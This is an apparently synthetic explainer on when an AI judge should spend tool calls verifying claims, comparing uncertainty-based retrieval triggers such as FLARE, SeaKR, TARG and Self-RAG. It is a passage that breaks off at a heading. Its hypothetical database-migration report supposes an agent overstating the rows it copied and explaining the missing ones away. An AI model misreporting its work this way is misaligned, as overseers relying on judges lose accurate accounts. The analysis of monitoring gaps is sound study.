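# Checking Only When Uncertain: Model Uncertainty as a Rule for When an AI Judge Should Verify a Claim

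## The judge's decision to check a claim, and the case for using uncertainty

An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's work, such as an answer, a summary or an AI agent's report on a finished job. Following instructions from developers, it returns a score, a preference between two candidates, or a decision to accept or reject. The practice spread because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics, which compare a text with a reference text, work poorly on open-ended tasks. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use these verdicts to rank models, to filter synthetic training data, and as the reward signal in reinforcement learning, where a model learns to produce whatever earns a high score. A wrong verdict can therefore distort a ranking or the training of another model.

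### Reading and checking

In the simplest arrangement, the judge sees only a fixed set of text. You et al. write this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work being judged, C is the supplied context (grading criteria, a reference answer, a partial log) and ŷ is the verdict. The judge has to fill any gaps in that text from its *parametric knowledge*, the information stored in the model's weights during training.

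This kind of judge cannot access some evidence. An agent may write that it has saved a file, but the judge cannot tell from that sentence whether the file exists. It also cannot see database records, the results of running a program or the live content of web pages. It lacks facts that its training did not supply or that have changed since, such as the current recommended dose of a drug.

You et al. define a tool-using judge as one that builds its verdict through explicit checks and uses their results. At least one check must obtain evidence, verify a specific point or reassess a judgement in light of another check. Grading the same text five times and taking a vote does not meet this definition. The judge works in a loop. It keeps a record of the work and of its findings so far, chooses an action such as a search or a database query, and adds the result to the record. It then either acts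 again or gives its verdict.

Some of these judges follow fixed rules that use the type of case to choose between a search engine, a code interpreter and a mathematical solver. Others judge by reading and call a tool only when the evidence they have looks weak. The second policy needs a way to tell when the evidence is weak, and the model's own uncertainty is the obvious candidate.

### Why a judge does not check everything

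Checking a piece of work often costs more than producing it. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-written misinformation, found that writing an article with Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost 1.38 US cents on average, while fact-checking it with an AI agent cost 17.89 cents, thirteen times as much. Web searches, at 2.5 cents each, made up roughly two-thirds of the checking cost. For the cheapest generators, checking cost more than a hundred times as much as writing. The checking costs are estimates, since the benchmark inferred the model's share from transcript length, but other prices are of a similar order. *ClaimCheck* (2025) gives about $3 per 100 claims for GPT-4o with web search, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list charges $10 per thousand searches, plus the cost of processing the retrieved text. At three cents a claim, checking a report with ten claims costs only 30 cents, but checking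 100,000 such reports costs $30,000.

Checks also take time, and the delays add up when one check depends on the result of another. You et al. note that such delays limit what a judge can do in live moderation and reinforcement learning. Many checks take more work than a web search. Testing a backup, for example, means restoring it on a spare machine.

In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of systems that verify citations, the tool-using versions cost two to five times as much as a single model call, without proportional gains. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured something similar for models that answer questions. Seven models described 500 entities drawn from real chat logs, once with no search and once with a compulsory search. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching and 0.86 with a search every time. A policy that searched only where searching turned out to help would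 have scored 0.94 with searches on 39% of the cases. The weaker GPT-OSS-120B gained much more from compulsory search, rising from 0.61 to 0.76, but the selective policy would still have scored higher, at 0.81. No real system can match that policy, because it requires seeing both outcomes before choosing. Still, the gap is large enough that it matters which cases are checked, not only how many.

### The terms of the decision

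A *claim* is a single statement in the judged output that the judge can accept or reject separately. A *check* is a tool call (a search, a calculation, a code run, a database query) that the judge makes to gather evidence about a claim. A *trigger* is the rule for deciding, from some signal, whether to make a check.

An *uncertainty score* is a number that should rise when a model is likely to be wrong. It can be computed from the model's probabilities, repeated answers or internal states. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that search and write reports, lists search triggers based on each of these, and others in which the model outputs a special symbol to request a search.

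There is a *need* for a check when the model would get the case wrong without one. Wu and colleagues measure it by running a model without the tool and marking a need wherever the score falls below an acceptable level. Need depends on both the model and the case, since a large model may recall what a small one has to look up. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) criticises earlier studies for labelling each question as needing a tool or not, regardless of which model answers it. Need also differs from *utility*, the amount by which a check improves or worsens the result. A model that is already right has nothing to gain from a check, so a check can help only where there is need. Even then, the model may gain nothing if the search returns useless results.

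An uncertainty score does not measure a claim's *checkability* or its *stakes*. Checkability is how well an available check can settle whether the claim is true. Stakes are how much harm would result from accepting the claim if it is false or rejecting it if it is true.

### Ranking and calibration

An uncertainty score can be good at one of two things, *ranking* and *calibration*, and useless at the other. It ranks well if verdicts that are more likely to be wrong get higher scores. It is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed error rates, so that about one in ten of the verdicts given a 10% chance of error are wrong. Suppose a judge has given five verdicts, two of them wrong, and two methods have each assigned a probability of error to every verdict.

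| Case | Verdict | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1% | 40% |
| 2 | right | 2% | 40% |
| 3 | right | 3% | 40% |
| 4 | wrong | 4% | 40% |
| 5 | wrong | 5% | 40% |

Method X ranks the verdicts perfectly. There are six ways to pair a wrong verdict with a right one, and the wrong verdict has the higher score in all six. AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, is the share of such pairs in which the wrong verdict scores higher, with ties counting half, so Method X gets 1. But its scores are far too low to use as probabilities of error, because they average 3% and the real error rate is 40%.

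Method Y is calibrated, since two of the five verdicts marked 40% are wrong, but its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a constant score can be perfectly calibrated while giving no information about which predictions are doubtful.

A judge that checks whenever the estimated probability of error exceeds a fixed threshold needs calibrated probabilities, while a judge with a fixed budget of checks only needs the claims ranked correctly by how likely they are to be wrong. With a budget of two checks, the judge would find both errors using Method X but would be picking at random using Method Y. With a threshold of 20%, it would make no checks using Method X and five using Method Y.

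### Four claims about a database migration

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent has moved a company's customer records from an old database table to a new one and written a report on the job. A judge reads the report, which contains four claims, and must decide whether to check each one. All costs are in dollars.

| Claim | Judge's probability that it is false | Cost of accepting it if false | Cost of a check |
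|---|---|---|---|
| A. The agent copied all 4,812 rows | 2% | 500 | 1 |
| B. The old table dates from 2019 | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| C. The new layout is easier to maintain | 50% | 3 | no check exists |
| D. The company can restore the backup | 5% | 5,000 | 20 |

The judge can check A by counting the rows in both tables, and B by looking up the creation date in the database's own records. To check D, it has to restore the backup on a spare machine, which takes longer and costs more. No query can settle C, because people can reasonably disagree about what makes a layout easy to maintain, and the evidence would take years of use to gather.

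The consequences of errors vary just as widely. A wrong date leaves a small mistake in a document, while missing rows mean missing customer records. If the backup does not work, the company will probably not find out until it needs it.

The rule "check when the probability of error exceeds 20%" selects claims B and C, at 40% and 50%, and skips A and D, at 2% and 5%. The judge therefore spends a dollar checking a date whose error would cost a dollar, has no tool to check C, and accepts the row count and the backup on the agent's word. If the judge compared expected costs instead, it would check A and D. The rule would still choose B and C even if every probability in the table were perfectly calibrated.

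### The argument for the uncertainty rule

The rule still has advantages. The uncertainty score takes little extra compute, because the judge has to produce a verdict anyway. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, compute theirs from the probabilities the judge assigns when it writes "true" or "false", which takes a single pass through the model. A plausible principle also supports the rule. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Agents as Tool-Use Decision-Makers*, hold that an agent's behaviour should rest on a coherent account of what it knows, what it needs to know and how to acquire it. *Position: Agent Should Invoke External Tools ONLY When Epistemically Necessary*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, is stricter. It defines a tool call as epistemically necessary when the agent cannot complete the task reliably by reasoning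 over what it already has, and it would rule out all other calls. On this view, the judge's uncertainty seems a natural way to estimate whether a check is necessary.

There is also evidence from question answering, where *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) scored each answer by how improbable the model's own words were, adjusted for length. When the method accepted answers with higher uncertainty without a search, their accuracy fell steadily on two standard sets of questions, so the score did carry information about error.

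To get from there to a rule for judges takes four premises:

1. **Low confidence finds the errors.** When a verdict is wrong, its uncertainty score is usually higher than when a verdict is right.
2. **A check would settle them.** For the claims with high scores, some available tool call returns evidence that decides the matter.
3. **Errors cost about the same.** Accepting one false claim does about as much harm as accepting another.
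4. **The judge's confidence and verdict follow the evidence.** The score reflects how well the evidence supports the claim, and the verdict changes when a check turns up evidence against it.

If all four premises hold, a judge with a limited budget does best by checking the claims it is least certain about. The value of a check depends on how likely the verdict is to be wrong, whether the check can correct it, and how serious the error would be. Premises 2 and 3 make the last two factors roughly equal across claims, so only the likelihood of error distinguishes them, and premise 1 provides a way to rank claims by it. Premise 4 keeps the score from drifting for irrelevant reasons and ensures that a check has an effect. The argument also assumes that all checks use about the same amount of the budget, which is false even in the small example, where the amounts range from 1 to 20.

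Each premise can fail even if the others hold. If the agent actually copied 4,790 rows, the judge's acceptance of claim A at 2% uncertainty is a *confident error*, a wrong verdict with a low uncertainty score. Premise 1 then fails in a case where a one-dollar count would have caught the mistake. Claim C violates premise 2. The judge's doubt about it is real, but it comes from the vagueness of "easier to maintain", which no search will remove. Lin and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that ambiguity in a request calls for clarification and a missing fact calls for retrieval, and that a single number covering both is not enough to identify the right response. Claim D violates premise 3, exceeding claim B by a factor of 5,000.

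Premise 4 can fail before or after the check. A fluent paragraph in the report about how carefully the agent made the backup might lower the judge's doubt from 15% to 5%, though it contains no evidence that the backup works. Or the judge might count the rows, find 4,790, and accept claim A anyway because the report describes the missing rows as duplicates. A tool can also return a wrong result. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, notes that most of them address whether to call a tool but not how to handle errors in what the tool returns.

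### From answering questions to judging

The methods behind the rule come from *adaptive retrieval*. Retrieval means fetching documents and placing them in a model's prompt before it answers, and adaptive retrieval does this only when a signal indicates that the model is unsure. Researchers developed it for question answering. Wu and colleagues observe that this work deals with a single knowledge-seeking tool and treats uncertainty as a proxy for whether to call it. Using the same signal to decide when a judge should check a claim is a recent extension. Badshah and colleagues do this explicitly. Their judge searches the web when unsure and, if it is still unsure afterwards, *abstains*, giving no verdict and marking the case for a person. They note that existing methods with guaranteed error rates had mostly filtered the answers of the model under test and left the judge's errors uncontrolled.

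Moving from answering questions to judging claims changes what the uncertainty score measures. When a model answers a trivia question, the score measures its uncertainty about its own answer. The fact it needs is usually public and may well have been in its training data, so low uncertainty can be a sign that the model knows it. A judge assesses a statement that another system wrote, often about something private. The judge's training data could not have included the number of rows in this company's new table, so its 2% for claim A can only reflect how plausible such a sentence looks in such a report. The sentence would look just as plausible if the agent had lost twenty-two rows.

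## Triggers computed from probabilities, repeated answers and internal states

The simplest triggers need no training. A program runs a search whenever the model's uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. The score usually comes from probabilities. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before picking each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers have built many triggers from these probabilities. The triggers differ mostly in which tokens they count and how much extra computation they use to get a better score.

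### FLARE: testing every token of a draft

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, proposed FLARE, which makes its decision sentence by sentence:

1. The program searches with the user's question, and the model writes its first sentence with the results in the prompt.
2. The model drafts the next sentence without any documents.
3. The program compares the probability of every token in the draft with a threshold θ between 0 and 1. If none falls below θ, the draft stands and the model moves on to the next sentence.
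4. If any token falls below θ, the program builds a search query from the draft. It either deletes the tokens whose probability is below a second threshold β, or has another model write a question to which the doubtful phrase would be the answer.
5. The new search results replace the old ones, and the model writes the sentence again with the results in view.

Step 4 is meant to keep the model's own mistakes out of the search query. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", when he attended the University of Delaware. Searching for the whole sentence may return pages about the wrong university. Searching for "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" avoids that.

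Suppose a model drafts the true sentence "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932" and each word is one token. The probabilities are invented.

| The | Sydney | Harbour | Bridge | opened | in | 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

With θ = 0.4, every token passes and the model keeps the draft. With θ = 0.8, the word "opened" triggers a search, because the model also gave some probability to "was completed" and "was inaugurated". Jiang and colleagues used 0.8 on three of their test sets and 0.4 on the fourth. The model's uncertainty here is about which verb to use, while the date, the part that could be false, has a probability of 0.91.

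If the model picks its words at random in proportion to their probabilities, it will occasionally write "debuted", which has a probability of 0.02, instead of "opened". That fires the trigger at both thresholds, although the claim is the same and still true. A missed error is more dangerous for a judge than an unnecessary check. If the model had given the wrong year a probability of 0.91 and used the common verb, a threshold of 0.4 would have missed the error.

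Jiang and colleagues justify the rule with earlier findings that large models tend to be well calibrated, so a low probability often means the model lacks knowledge. A probability can also be low because there are several good ways to phrase a sentence, and the lowest token probability does not distinguish between these causes.

FLARE's results are dated because they come from text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model available in early 2023. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that each require two facts from Wikipedia, the model's answer exactly matched the reference answer 28.2% of the time without searching, 39.4% with one search at the start and 51.0% with FLARE. Much of that gain came from better queries. Searching before every sentence scored 48.8% when the query was a draft of that sentence and 39.0% when it was the previous sentence.

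The trigger mattered more on StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions need general knowledge. A single search at the start lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. When Jiang and colleagues raised θ so that the program searched for more than half of the sentences, accuracy on StrategyQA fell. On 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy levelled off once the program searched for around 60% of sentences. They found no significant gain on short dialogue replies or open-ended explanations.

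### DRAGIN and ETC: which tokens count, and when

Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, tried to stop unimportant words from firing the trigger. Their score for a token multiplies three numbers:

score = H × a × s

H is the *entropy* of the model's probabilities at that position, H = −Σ p ln p, summed over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token and grows as the probability spreads out. The second factor, a, is the largest attention weight that any later token gives to this one. Attention weights are internal numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, so a is high for a word that shapes later text. The last factor, s, is 0 for very common words such as "in" and "the", and 1 for all others.

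In the bridge example, suppose the verb position has an entropy of 1.1 and an attention weight of 0.1, while the year has an entropy of 0.5 and a weight of 0.4. The scores are 0.11 and 0.20. Both are below 0.3, the lowest threshold that Su and colleagues tried on one of their test sets, so with that threshold the program does not search. The verb's entropy is the same whether the model wrote "opened" or "debuted", because it is calculated from all the options at that position. One drawback is that the program cannot score a token as soon as it appears, because the score depends on attention from later tokens.

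Su and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 and Vicuna, open models from 2023, so these results are also dated. To compare only the timing of searches, they gave every method the same kind of query, the last complete sentence. On IIRC, a set of reading questions whose source passages leave out some of the needed facts, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave 18.7% exact answers with DRAGIN's timing, 17.1% with a search after every sentence and 12.8% with FLARE's timing. When each method used its own queries, however, a single search on the original question did slightly better on IIRC than DRAGIN, 19.6% against 18.5%.

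FLARE did badly in these tests. On HotpotQA, another set of questions that combine several facts, the same Llama 2 model scored 18.0% with FLARE and 22.3% without search. FLARE also searched at very different rates with different models, averaging 5.5 searches per question on IIRC with Llama 2 and 0.3 with Vicuna, a model of the same size. Differences in settings may explain part of that gap, but a threshold that suits one model may not suit another.

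*Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that by the time a token's probability is low enough to fire a trigger, the model may already have written an error that affects the rest of the answer. Its method, ETC (Entropy-Trend Constraint), tracks how fast entropy is rising from token to token (the first differences) and whether the rise is speeding up (the second differences).

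If four tokens have entropies of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, the first differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the second differences are 0.2 and 0.3. A rule that fires when entropy exceeds 1.0 acts at the fourth token, while one that fires when the second difference exceeds 0.15 acts at the third. Li and colleagues report that ETC beat strong competing methods on six question-answering datasets with three models, while using fewer searches. Acting earlier matters most in long answers, where an early mistake can affect more of the text that follows. A judge that returns a single word produces no entropy trend to measure, but one that writes out its reasoning first does.

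### Rowen and SeaKR: agreement between repeated answers

Several methods generate more than one answer to the same question and measure how far the answers agree. A model that has learned a fact should give the same answer each time, but a model guessing a date may give a different year on every attempt, even if each year has a fairly high probability when the model generates it.

A model can make the same mistake every time it answers a question, so comparing its repeated answers can miss errors. *Rowen* (2024) instead compares answers across languages, across models, or both, and searches if they conflict. On StrategyQA, the cross-language version reached 74.0% accuracy, the cross-model version 72.4% and the version using both 75.6%. Adaptive-RAG, which trains a small model to sort questions by complexity, reached 68.5%. These 2024 results, like the others from that period, show that the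 approach worked on the models of the time.

Comparing answers as text can treat "1932" and "in the year 1932" as different answers, though they mean the same thing. *SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The model generates 20 continuations of the same prompt. For each one, the program takes the middle layer's hidden state at the end-of-text token, which summarises everything before it. It then computes the inner product of every pair of these 20 vectors, arranges the results in a 20-by-20 grid called a Gram matrix, and takes the determinant.

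The determinant is small if the vectors point in nearly the same direction and large if they spread out. For two vectors of length 1, it is 1 minus the square of the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine is 0.99, the determinant is about 0.02, and if it is 0.5, the determinant is 0.75. The natural logarithms of these values are about −3.9 and −0.3. SeaKR adds a small correction to the matrix to keep the calculation stable, and searches when the score is above −6.

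Yao and colleagues work through a question about which of two film directors lived longer. The model drafted a birth date of 7 July 1929 for Alejandro Jodorowsky with an uncertainty score of −4.4, above the search threshold of −6, so the program searched. The search engine returned three passages. SeaKR recomputed the score with each passage in the prompt and kept the one that lowered it most, to −4.91. That passage, which the search engine had ranked second, gave the correct date, 17 February 1929. The score worked well for choosing between passages, but it stayed above −6 even with the right answer in the prompt, so a program that kept searching until the score fell below −6 would have continued.

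Yao and colleagues tested the score by replacing it with simpler ones and comparing the results on 500 questions from each of three sets. They measured F1, the overlap in words between the model's answer and the reference answer.

| Source of the uncertainty score | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states (SeaKR) | 37.8 | 38.1 | 36.1 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 36.0 | 37.5 | 34.8 |
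| Asking the model if it knows enough | 33.9 | 37.3 | 34.2 |
| No trigger, search at every step | 35.7 | 37.6 | 35.8 |

Hidden states performed best on every set, but beat entropy by less than two points. The trigger alone added little, since searching at every step lowered performance by only 0.3 points on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, and 0.5 on HotpotQA. Removing SeaKR's choice between passages lowered performance more than removing its trigger. Because SeaKR uses the same score to trigger searches and choose passages, the table probably also reflects how well each score selects evidence. The model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, so this is another historical result.

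### TARG: one decision from a short draft

*Retrieval as a Decision* (Wang, Wei and Ling, 2025) presents TARG, a method that decides only once per question whether to search. The model drafts the first 20 tokens of an answer without documents, and the program scores that draft. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program searches and the model answers with the results. Otherwise the model answers from memory. Wang and colleagues compare three ways to score the draft.

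*Mean token entropy* is the average of H over the draft:

U = (1/k) Σ H, where k is the number of tokens.

The *top-two margin* uses only the two most likely tokens at each position. Let g be the gap between their *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The gap equals ln(p₁/p₂), the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. TARG turns each gap into a number that shrinks as the gap grows, then averages:

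U = (1/k) Σ exp(−g/3)

Here are both for a draft of two tokens, where only two options have any probability at each position.

| Position | Probabilities | Entropy H | Gap g | exp(−g/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.20 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Mean | | 0.51 | | 0.74 |

For the third score, the model drafts the opening five times with some randomness. At each position, the program takes 1 minus the share of drafts that have the most common token there. If four drafts have the same token and one has another, the value is 0.2. The program averages these values over the 20 positions.

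Thresholding the margin score gives the same decisions as thresholding the average gap for a single token, but not for an average over several tokens, contrary to a proof in the paper. Two drafts with gaps of 0 and 6 and of 3 and 3 have the same average gap, but their margin scores are 0.57 and 0.37. A threshold of 0.5 would send only the first to the search engine. The margin score is therefore more sensitive to one very ambiguous token than the average gap is, which makes it a little closer to FLARE.

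The main empirical claim is that entropy works less well on newer models, whose probabilities are more concentrated on a single token, while the margin still works well. On TriviaQA trivia questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 2024 searched for 52.4% of questions when entropy was the trigger, and gave exact answers to 74.4% of all questions. With the margin as the trigger, it searched for 0.1% and gave exact answers to 83.8%. It scored 80.8% when it never searched and 67.6% when it always searched.

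These figures support the claim less well than they seem to. A policy that searches for one question in a thousand can change accuracy by at most 0.1 points compared with never searching, yet the reported gain is 3 points, so something else must have differed between the two runs. And since searching lowered accuracy in this setup, any score that almost never triggers a search will look better than one that triggers it half the time. A comparison at equal search rates is fairer, and the paper gives one for Qwen2.5, another small model from 2024, on questions about obscure entities. Both scores triggered a search for 12.4% of the questions, and accuracy was 23.0% with the margin and 22.4% with the other score.

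Wang and colleagues also ran FLARE with θ = 0.5 and at most one search per question, and it searched on 98% to 100% of the questions. Answer length accounts for some of this. If each token has an independent 3% chance of falling below the threshold, a 20-token answer triggers a search 46% of the time and a 100-token answer 95% of the time. A rule that depends on the single least probable token triggers more often as the text gets longer, even if the model's knowledge stays the same.

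TARG's threshold is easy to set for a fixed search budget. To search for 20% of questions, the user scores a sample of questions and picks the threshold that 20% of them exceed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold may shift with the model, the prompt or the subject, so the user has to repeat this whenever one of them changes.

### *Decide Then Retrieve*: the score against asking the model

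The method in *Decide Then Retrieve*, published in January 2026, has the model write a complete short answer and computes the *length-normalised log-probability* of its tokens:

u = −(1/T) Σ ln p, where T is the number of tokens and p is the probability of each token in the answer.

For the bridge sentence, the negative logarithms of the seven probabilities add up to 0.747, so u = 0.107. With "debuted" at 0.02 in place of "opened", u rises to 0.60. The rare word still matters, but here averaging with the other tokens reduces its effect. The paper's thresholds of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01 are much lower than either value. With a threshold of 0.001, an answer is accepted without a search only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 99.9%.

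Dilution can also hide a real problem. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a date and 0.99 to every other token. Then u is 0.35 for a two-token answer containing the date, but only 0.04 for a 20-token sentence containing it. *Decide Then Retrieve* avoids most of this by asking for answers of a word or phrase, but a judge that scores longer sentences would have to correct for the dilution.

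The obvious alternative is to ask a model whether it needs to search. The paper tried this with the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, using a yes-or-no prompt about whether the question required external information. The table gives averages over five question sets, with the uncertainty threshold at 0.001. "New search" is the paper's own method, which also searches with a passage the model has written in answer to the question.

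| Policy | Searches, 7B answering | Exact answers | Searches, 72B answering | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.8% | 0% | 31.9% |
| Always search | 100% | 35.8% | 100% | 38.8% |
| Ask the 7B model | 0.1% | 22.9% | 0.1% | 31.9% |
| Ask the 72B model | 51.4% | 32.0% | 51.4% | 38.5% |
| Uncertainty score | 92.4% | 36.0% | 83.5% | 39.6% |
| Always search, new search | 100% | 37.8% | 100% | 39.8% |
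| Uncertainty score, new search | 92.4% | 37.9% | 83.5% | 40.3% |

Asking the 7B model whether it needed to search did not work, because it almost never requested a search, even though it got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong without one. The 72B model requested searches far more often, but its decisions suited its own knowledge better than they suited the 7B model's. Letting the 72B model decide when the 7B model should search gave accuracy nearly four points lower than searching every time.

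The uncertainty score did better than both, but its advantage is smaller than the headline figures suggest, because most of the improvement over ordinary search comes from the new search method. The trigger alone added 0.2 points for the small model and 0.8 for the large one, and it saved only 8% to 17% of searches. When the large model decided for itself when to search, it saved almost half of the searches and lost only 0.3 points compared with always searching. A user who pays by the search might well prefer that. The comparison would be more informative if both methods had searched equally often. With the new search method, raising the uncertainty threshold to 0.01 cut the large model's searches to 70.5% with almost no loss of accuracy, so the score can save more searches than the table shows.

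The paper also derives when a model should search. Let P_param be the probability that the model answers correctly from memory, P_ret the probability that the search returns the right passages, and P_gen the probability that the model then uses them correctly. If the model always fails when the passages are wrong, it should search only when P_ret × P_gen > P_param. With P_ret = 0.7 and P_gen = 0.8, searching gives a correct answer 56% of the time, so it helps a model that would be right 50% of the time from memory. If P_ret falls to 0.6, searching succeeds only 48% of the time, and the same model should answer from memory. Because the uncertainty score estimates only P_param, the best threshold depends on the search tool as well as the model.

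### What the scores need and what they cost

For a judge that answers only "true" or "false", the choice between these formulas hardly matters, because entropy, margin and log-probability all depend on a single number, the probability of the more likely answer. In the migration example, the judge gave claim A a 2% chance of being false and claim B 40%. The entropies are 0.10 and 0.67, the margin scores 0.27 and 0.87, and the negative log-probabilities of the likelier answers 0.02 and 0.51. All three formulas rank B as more uncertain than A, and they would rank any other set of claims identically. The rankings can differ only when the judge writes several tokens, such as when it gives its reasons.

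The triggers a judge's operator can compute depend on their access to the model. Many of the strongest models are *closed*, meaning users send text to a provider and get text back, sometimes with token probabilities.

| Method | What the program must see | Usable with a closed model? | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | Probability of each token written | If the provider returns it | One draft per sentence, plus one rewrite per search |
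| DRAGIN | All probabilities and attention weights | No | One run, restarted at each search |
| Rowen | Answers only | Yes | Several answers per question, plus a comparison |
| SeaKR | Hidden states | No | 20 drafts per step, more after a search |
| TARG, entropy | All probabilities | Approximately, from the top few | One 20-token draft, then the answer |
| TARG, margin | Top two probabilities | If the provider returns them | One 20-token draft, then the answer |
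| TARG, repeated drafts | Drafts only | Yes | Five 20-token drafts, then the answer |
| ETC | All probabilities | Approximately, from the top few | One run, restarted at each search |
| *Decide Then Retrieve* | Probability of each token written | If the provider returns it | One short answer, plus two calls per search |

Su and colleagues acknowledge that DRAGIN cannot run where a provider hides attention weights, and Yao and colleagues make the same point about hidden states. Jiang and colleagues had only API access to their model, but FLARE still worked because the provider returned token probabilities. Where a provider returns only text, the remaining options are repeated answers and asking the model directly.

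The methods differ in computing by more than the number of searches suggests. If FLARE writes a ten-sentence answer and searches for half of the sentences, the model runs about 15 times. SeaKR generates 20 drafts before each reasoning step. After a search, it scores three passages in the same way, which takes another 60. Yao and colleagues report that running the 20 drafts in parallel takes about as long as running one, but this does not reduce the amount of computing. *Decide Then Retrieve* needs one model call for a question it answers from memory and three for a question it searches: the first answer, the model-written passage and the final answer. With its lowest threshold, more than 80% of questions needed three calls.

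## Triggers a model is trained to emit

Developers can also train a model to write a search request into its own output, or train a small classifier to decide whether to search before the model answers. The training signal determines what the trigger responds to. In some methods, another AI model writes the labels. In others, developers record which questions the model got right, or reward it for correct answers.

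### Self-RAG and its reflection tokens

*SELF-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) added four kinds of special symbols, called reflection tokens, to the vocabulary of Llama 2 and trained the model to write them among its sentences.

| Kind | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Whether to search before the next sentence | yes, no, continue with the passage already found |
| Relevance | Whether a passage helps with the request | relevant, irrelevant |
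| Support | How far the passage backs the sentence | fully, partially, not at all or contradicted |
| Usefulness | How helpful the whole answer looks | 5 (best) to 1 |

The usefulness rating does not depend on whether the answer is true, so a false answer can earn a 5.

Because human labels are expensive, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 write them. For the retrieval token, they gave it an instruction and asked whether web documents would help produce a better response. The prompt included seven solved examples. For sentences later in an answer, a second prompt also included the sentence and the passage already found. GPT-4 chose "continue" if the passage verified the sentence, "no" if the sentence needed no factual verification, and "yes" if more evidence was needed. They collected roughly 4,000 to 20,000 labels of each kind, checked 20 of each by hand, and agreed with 19 of the retrieval labels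 and 16 of the usefulness ratings.

Training then took two stages:

1. **The critic.** Asai and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to reproduce GPT-4's labels. On labels held back for testing, it matched GPT-4 on 93.8% of retrieval decisions, 93.5% of support ratings, 80.2% of relevance ratings and 73.5% of usefulness ratings.
2. **The generator.** They ran the critic over about 146,000 existing pairs of instructions and answers. Where the critic called for a search, a program fetched passages, the critic rated them, and the program inserted one into the answer along with the tokens. Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters then learned to predict this annotated text word by word. The training skipped the inserted passages, so the generator did not learn to write them itself.

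The finished generator writes both the answer and the tokens, and no longer needs the critic. An operator can let it search whenever "yes" is the likeliest retrieval token, or set a threshold δ and search when

p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) > δ

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.06 and "no" 0.18, "yes" has 0.25 of their combined probability. Asai and colleagues used a threshold of δ = 0.2 for most tasks, so the program would search even though "no" is three times as likely. They set δ to 0 for a task that required citations.

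After a search, the generator writes a separate continuation for each passage, and the program ranks them. Each continuation's score is the probability of its text plus a weighted sum of the scores from the relevance, support and usefulness tokens, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.5. The support score is the probability of "fully" plus half the probability of "partially". A passage with probabilities of 0.6 for full support, 0.3 for partial and 0.1 for none has a support score of 0.75.

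Asai and colleagues varied δ on two tasks, and the number of searches fell sharply on both as δ rose. Accuracy fell more on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure entities, than on PubHealth, where the model judges whether public-health claims are true. PubHealth is closer to an AI judge's work. Searching less may have reduced accuracy only slightly there because the model already knew the answers, or because the passages did not help. Retrieval gave little benefit to most of the other models on PubHealth, and ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 70.1% to 54.7% when it received retrieved passages.

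### An answer with its tokens

For their human evaluation, Asai and colleagues printed this short biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov. The passage the program found gives his date of birth and professions, and says he led the jury of the 2003 Moscow film festival.

| Sentence | Tokens | Does the passage back it? |
|---|---|---|
| He is a Russian film director, screenwriter and producer, born on 28 June 1948. | Retrieval: yes. Relevance: relevant. Support: fully. | Yes |
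| He was born in Moscow. | Retrieval: continue. | No, it gives no birthplace |
| He is the president of the Russian Guild of Film Producers. | Retrieval: continue. Usefulness: 5. | No, it does not mention the guild |

The tokens on the first sentence are correct. Before each of the next two sentences, the model wrote "continue", so the program did not search again, and the model added two statements that its evidence did not cover. The retrieval token comes before the sentence, so the model has to choose it before writing the claim.

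The support token can also be wrong. When asked who wrote *The Lie*, the model named Sam Harris. It rated its passage relevant, its answer fully supported and the answer's usefulness 5. The passage was about *Lying*, an essay by Harris, and the human annotators marked both the relevance and support tokens as wrong.

### What a reflection token measures

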